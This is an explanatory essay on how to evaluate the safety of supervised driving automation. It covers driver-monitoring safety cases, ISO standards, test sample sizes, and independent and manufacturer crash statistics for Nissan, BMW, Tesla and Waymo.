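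The reply is that designers have to treat foreseeable misuse as an operating condition, like rain. The NTSB has used this reasoning since at least 2020, when it asked for monitoring standards that "account for foreseeable misuse". In a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged. In another, at Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB has found inattention caused by overreliance in every Level 2 crash it has investigated. These investigations don't measure how common the behaviour is, but manufacturers can now foresee it.

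In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving. The large difference between makes is further evidence that drivers' characters aren't the whole explanation, although different makes also attract different buyers.

Both sides can agree on the facts and still fail to address each other's arguments, because blame and prevention are separate questions. A court may reasonably hold a drunk driver fully responsible for two deaths, but a designer who considers only the driver's guilt learns nothing that would protect the next person standing beside a broken-down car. Still, a maker that foresees misuse isn't obliged to prevent all of it regardless of the burden. The maker also has to ask whether a remedy exists, whether it would probably have worked, and what burden it would place on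 other drivers.

By that test, the case against Ford is weakest on alcohol, for which regulators had set no performance standard. It is stronger on the phone, which a second camera might have detected, and strongest on speed. Ford had already built a feature that could hold the car near the speed limit, but it let drivers use hands-free mode in roadworks with that feature switched off.

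## Testing driver and automation together, before and after release

Crash investigations don't show how often drivers fail to correct the automation, so a carmaker has to test drivers and automation together before the system goes on sale, and then compare crash rates among its customers. The test before release should show that ordinary drivers, after long uneventful use, still correct the failures that the system produces. A maker can easily miss one of these conditions by testing engineers who know the software, limiting sessions to half an hour, or testing only how drivers respond to loud takeover requests when the system can also fail silently.

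### The safety case for a supervisor

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Koopman and Osyk propose one for companies that test automated cars on public roads. The company has to support three claims:

1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor handles the failure adequately.
3. The automation fails in ways, and at a frequency, that a person can supervise.

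Each claim needs its own evidence. Recordings of drivers' eyes over long trips help test the first, and staged failures on a test track help test the second. For the third, the company needs a record of what the software gets wrong and how much warning drivers have. Suppose a driver at 110 km/h can't tell that the car has overlooked a stopped lorry until it is 60 metres away. Stopping takes 67 metres under firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, so even a perfectly alert driver would hit the lorry, and a camera that monitors the driver wouldn't prevent the crash.

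The first claim is much harder to support for a car on sale. A company can train its test drivers, limit their shifts and dismiss those who look at their phones. It has no such control over its customers, and it can't observe how they use the car until after release.

### Controllability and foreseeable misuse

Two international standards deal with parts of this problem. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well people could avoid the harm (called controllability).

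| Class | Who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | People in general |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers |
| C2 | At least 90% of drivers |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% of drivers |

The three ratings together determine how rigorously the maker must develop the part, from level A to level D, the strictest. For a hazard of the highest severity that comes up in everyday driving, a C3 rating leads to level D, C2 to level C, and C1 to level B. Assuming that drivers will cope therefore saves the maker a lot of work, and the maker should support this assumption with evidence from driver monitoring and long trials.

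The classes suit rare faults better than the everyday limits of driving automation. Even C1 allows 1 driver in 100 to fail. That adds little risk if a component breaks once in a hundred million miles. But if the software makes a dangerous error every 500 miles, drivers must catch all but about 1 in 1,070 of those errors to match the average human crash rate. The standard also assumes that the driver has a licence, isn't tired and obeys the law, which fits a supervising driver better at the start of a trip than after three hours.

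Many dangerous failures happen while the automation is working as designed, as when a car using Ford's BlueCruise at 75 mph did not slow for a stopped car. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design can't handle the situation, or when people misuse the system in ways the maker could have foreseen. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict its use, and then search for hazardous situations they haven't thought of.

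Under ISO 21448, a carmaker must consider that a driver may read messages while the car steers, even if the manual forbids it. The maker has to examine how this misuse would come about, what would happen if the car then overlooked an obstacle, and which measures would make this less likely. But it chooses its own criterion for acceptable risk, so two companies can both follow the standard and accept very different miss rates.

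### How many drivers a test needs

Suppose the maker stages one failure for each of *n* drivers, and all of them correct it. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest tests.

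| Drivers tested, with no misses | Miss rates the result rules out |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above about 14% |
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,210 | Above about 1 in 1,070 |

So even if all 30 drivers in a test correct the failure, the true miss rate could still be nearly 1 in 10. The guidance in ISO 26262 treats 20 successful trials as evidence only that at least 85% of drivers can control a failure. A bad design can also pass by luck. If drivers miss 1 failure in 20, there is a 21% chance that a group of 30 will correct every one. If one driver out of 30 misses, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 15%.

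Small tests are much better at revealing a bad design than at showing that a design is good. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, 28% of drivers hit the obstacle. At that rate, a test with ten drivers has a 96% chance of producing at least one crash.

Each driver provides only one real surprise, because after seeing the car fail they will watch for the next failure. The maker therefore needs 300 drivers for 300 trials and can't show ten failures to each of 30 drivers instead. If each driver first has to use the car for a month, the trials take 300 car-months, or ten months with a fleet of 30 cars. The month-long study of Tesla's Autopilot by Mueller and colleagues had 14 drivers.

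There is also no good place to stage the failure. On a public road it would endanger people, drivers in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, and drivers who arrive at a test track suspect that something is about to happen. All this makes a test likely to underestimate the miss rate. A maker could instead begin with a limited release and record how customers deal with real failures. If the software fails once every 10,000 miles, 300 customers who each drive 10,000 miles with it in a year will encounter about 300 failures in total. The drawback is that these failures also put other road users at risk.

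### Why a software update may need a new test

A software update can invalidate a good test result even if it only removes failures. Suppose a maker tests software that needs correcting every 100 miles, and the 300 drivers in the test correct every staged failure. An update then reduces failures to one every 10,000 miles. Drivers now get far less practice at correcting the car than those in the test had, so the maker no longer knows what share of failures they will miss.

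An update can also change how the automation fails. Software that used to drift slowly out of its lane, which a driver can feel, may now hold the lane perfectly but occasionally follow the wrong one at roadworks. Or the update may extend the operational design domain, change a status symbol or relax the warnings for looking away. Any of these changes can affect one of the claims in Koopman and Osyk's safety case.

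A maker can skip the 300-driver trial if the new version would be safe enough even with drivers missing every failure. It then only has to establish the failure rate. Other updates need the trial, but one with a month of uneventful driving takes longer than many companies wait between updates, so customers may no longer have the tested version when the results arrive.

### Crash rates of older cars with partial automation

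The most careful independent studies after release come from the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 American states to study Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Some of these cars had partial automation, some had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, and some had neither. She calculated crashes per mile on motorways, adjusting for state, model year, and the age and sex of the driver on the insurance policy. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or unintentionally left its lane.

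The results for the Nissan Rogue initially appear to favour automation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist hit the vehicle ahead 62% less often than Rogues without crash-avoidance features. For lane departures, the IIHS (2024) press release gives a reduction of 44%, but the figures in Cicchino's study work out to 34%.

Emergency braking could explain much of the first reduction, so Cicchino also compared cars with ProPILOT Assist to cars with only the crash-avoidance features. She then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

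| Crash type | Motorways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Leaving the lane | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The reductions were at least as large on slow roads as on motorways. If the automation were preventing these crashes, the reductions should be much larger on motorways, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains them. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark. People who pay for an optional system may also drive differently.

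Cicchino found that partial automation had no significant effect on lane departures for BMWs. She left out their rear-end crashes because the BMWs with partial automation also had more capable emergency braking. HLDI's earlier studies of claims for the same Nissans and BMWs had similar results. Forward collision warning and emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's vehicles by 8% for the Rogue and 13% for the BMWs, and adding partial automation did not significantly reduce them further. According to Cicchino, a 2022 study of General Motors cars by Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference with Super Cruise either. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows".

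These studies record whether a car has partial automation, not whether it was on, so they don't show that the system is harmless. Cicchino cites a field study in which Volvo drivers used theirs for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles. Suppose BMW drivers used the system for 15% of their motorway miles, and it doubled their rate of lane departures while it was on. Their overall rate would rise by 15%. The confidence interval for the BMWs runs from 32% lower to 17% higher, so the study can't rule out a doubling while the system was on, or a large benefit. The systems are also early designs, and Cicchino points out that Nissan and BMW no longer sell them in that form.

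### Crash rates with automatic emergency braking

Emergency braking is one example of a clear effect. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data, published *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* in 2025. The study combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states.

| Crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead | Reduction with emergency braking |
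|---|---|
| All | 49.1% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% |

The researchers didn't know how far the cars had driven, so they estimated exposure from how often other drivers ran into the back of them, which emergency braking shouldn't affect. Suppose cars without the feature hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so only 50 times per 100. The estimated reduction is then 50%. This method would overstate the benefit of a system that often brakes for no reason, because such a car gets hit from behind more often. But the result for all crashes is almost identical to Cicchino's 49% for the Rogue, which she based on mileage.

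The partnership also found that emergency braking had improved, reducing these crashes by 45.5% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in 2021 to 2023. Because emergency braking is a backup and the driver keeps driving, one would expect better technology to go together with fewer crashes, as it has here. Mueller reports that drivers also leave it on. Researchers who checked cars at dealerships in 2023 found it active in 93% of them. Its effect is therefore far easier to detect than the effect of a system people switch on for part of a trip. She also reports that NHTSA wants to postpone its new standard for emergency braking from 2029 to 2031.

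Lane centring added little. Cars with lane departure warning and lane-keeping assistance, which steers only when the car is about to leave its lane, ran off the road 5.3% less often than cars without them. The reduction was 4.4% for cars that also had lane centring. Only the cars with lane centring showed a significant reduction in serious and fatal crashes, of 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 21%. These figures again cover all driving, whether or not the features were on.

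### Manufacturers' claims about newer systems

Most public figures on newer supervised systems come from the companies that sell them. Tesla counts 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make the car and its supervising driver eight times safer.

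The claim is about the driver and software together, because drivers correct many of the software's errors before they become collisions. It therefore can't show that the software would be safe alone. It may show that the pair is safer than an ordinary driver, depending on several details of the count.

**Crash definition.** In 2025 Tesla executives claimed that the system was ten times safer than human drivers. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted other drivers' crashes if a vehicle needed towing. Many cars need towing after a crash that sets off no airbag. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell from ten times to about three times.

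The average Tesla in that comparison was 4.1 years old, and the average American car was 12.8. Newer cars of any make have more safety features, so Koopman prefers, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, to compare Teslas using the system with manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking and similar features active. In the figures Tesla published in November 2025, cars using the system on highways went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, against 5 million for those manually driven Teslas and 1.5 million for the average car. Switching to Koopman's comparison reduces the system's advantage from 5.9 times as many miles between major collisions to 1.8 times.

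**Road type.** Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million elsewhere, with or without automation. If 90% of automated miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, there will be 1.2 crashes per million automated miles and 2.4 per million manual miles. Automation will seem to halve the crash rate although it has no effect. Cicchino mentions that Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for motorway driving and found a smaller difference than Tesla had reported. Tesla now separates highways from other roads, but Koopman objects that its definition of a highway is unclear.

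**Drivers and conditions.** Driver age can bias the comparison in the same way as road type. If teenagers crash more often and seldom drive cars with an expensive option, the software will look safer partly because few teenagers use it. Drivers also choose when to use it. Koopman cites reports that the system switches off in sun glare, so some of the most difficult miles are counted as human driving.

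**Crashes after the system switches off.** Tesla counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over because the system can't handle a situation, then swerves and hits a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. In the experiments led by Merat, drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control. Koopman does credit Tesla with counting crashes regardless of who was to blame. That matters in a supervised car, because a maker could otherwise blame nearly every crash on the driver for failing to prevent it.

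Tesla's European figures avoid some of these problems. zecar explains that they compare cars in the same countries from the date each country approved the system, and that the manually driven Teslas had their active safety features on. EVWire reports that between 10 April and 26 July 2026, Tesla recorded no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles with the system and 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving. At the manual rate, there would have been between eight and nine collisions in 26.0 million miles, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the rule for tests without a miss, the true rate with the system is probably below 3 collisions per 26.0 million miles, which is about a third of the manual rate.

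This is the most favourable evidence for a supervised system among the figures here. But it doesn't show what caused the difference, because drivers chose which miles to automate and may have avoided rain, roadworks and heavy traffic. It also covers at most the first three and a half months after approval, when customers were still new to the system. If attention fades with uneventful use, the miss rate may rise later.

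Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports that Tesla presented its self-published statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, and that researchers consider them misleading. Koopman's conclusion about the November figures is that a fair comparison might or might not show that the system makes driving more dangerous.

### Gaps in American crash reports

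Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before. The rule applies if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. Ford had filed 35, and nine other makers had filed fewer than ten each.

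This doesn't show that Teslas are the most dangerous. More than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers in the American market had lane centring, so those companies should have crashes to report too, but they can only report the ones they know about. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that the cars sent automatically, whereas Ford's cars don't transmit whether an airbag has deployed. A company that detects more of its crashes therefore looks worse than one that waits for customers to complain. The NTSB concludes that the database probably undercounts such crashes.

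Automatic reporting may miss the crashes that matter most, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received any data.

The database also lacks the data needed to calculate crash rates. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles or the miles they cover. They added that Tesla, unlike other companies, regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential. NHTSA has described the database as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. It can provide that warning without mileage data, but it can't be used to check a claim about miles per crash.

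Even a trend within one company is hard to interpret. In the pseudonymous newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes with Tesla's system have risen faster than mileage, and also notes that the share of miles driven off the highway grew from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. If crashes are three times as common per mile off the highway, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% with no change in the software or the drivers.

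### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis allow a different comparison, because their crash rate doesn't depend on a supervising driver's attention. Mueller summarises a 2026 IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues of Waymo, the largest American operator. In driverless operation, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities and years, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. In crashes between vehicles, the Waymo car rarely struck the other vehicle.

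Researchers outside the company found these large reductions, which make it hard to argue that a car needs a human supervisor to be safe. However, the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the advantage over a sober driver in a new car is probably smaller. The researchers also had to judge which of Waymo's minor crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. Waymo chooses where its cars operate and maintains them itself, so the result doesn't carry over to a privately owned car that can be used on any road.

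The result doesn't automatically apply to other operators either. Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one per 57,000 miles. It compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 to one per 105,000 miles, and the two figures may be based on different definitions of a crash. Some of Tesla's robotaxis have also carried human safety monitors, so they are not purely an example of unsupervised driving.

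The IIHS could study Waymo because the company publishes its mileage voluntarily. It has asked NHTSA to make all operators report theirs every month.

### Comparing two versions of the same software

None of these comparisons shows whether a particular improvement raised or lowered the number of crashes. Comparing the months before and after an update doesn't either, since the weather, routes and customers change too. The best available method is for the maker to give the update to a randomly chosen half of the cars at once and to the other half six months later. Both groups then have the same mix of drivers, roads and weather, apart from chance differences. Many carmakers already release software in stages, so the main change would be choosing at random which cars get it first.

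The maker should compare crashes per mile driven, whether the system is on or off. Better software may encourage people to use it in heavy rain, which would raise the crash rate per automated mile even if those trips became safer. It may also cause crashes while it is off, such as when a driver wrongly believes it is on. Counting every crash avoids having to decide which ones the software caused. The comparison also has to last for months, because drivers won't lose their caution in the first week.

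If a major collision happens once every 5.3 million miles, such a comparison requires each group to drive about 1.5 billion miles to reliably detect a 25% increase. Over that distance, the group with the old software would have about 280 major collisions and the group with the new software about 350. Tesla's customers drive enough for that, but a smaller carmaker would have to include minor collisions, which are more frequent, or settle for detecting only large changes.

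Records of corrected failures would reveal more from the same miles. The table uses invented numbers for two versions of the software.

| Per 100 million miles | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that drivers miss | 1% | 6% |
| Resulting crashes | 100 | 120 |

The maker couldn't be confident from the crash totals alone that the new version had increased crashes, because 100 and 120 could easily differ by chance. But the records would leave little doubt that drivers were missing a larger share of the car's silent failures, and the maker could look for the cause before many more people were hurt. Engineers would have to find these failures afterwards by reviewing crashes and the moments when a driver suddenly braked or steered, because the car doesn't notice them.

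Releasing two versions at random lets a carmaker compare them, but it doesn't show whether either is safer than no automation. To find out, the carmaker could offer free trials to randomly chosen owners and compare their crashes with those of owners who weren't offered one. If few people accepted, the effect would be diluted, as it was for the Nissans and BMWs. Outside researchers could check either comparison if they had the crashes and mileage for each software version and type of road, but NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to report that mileage.
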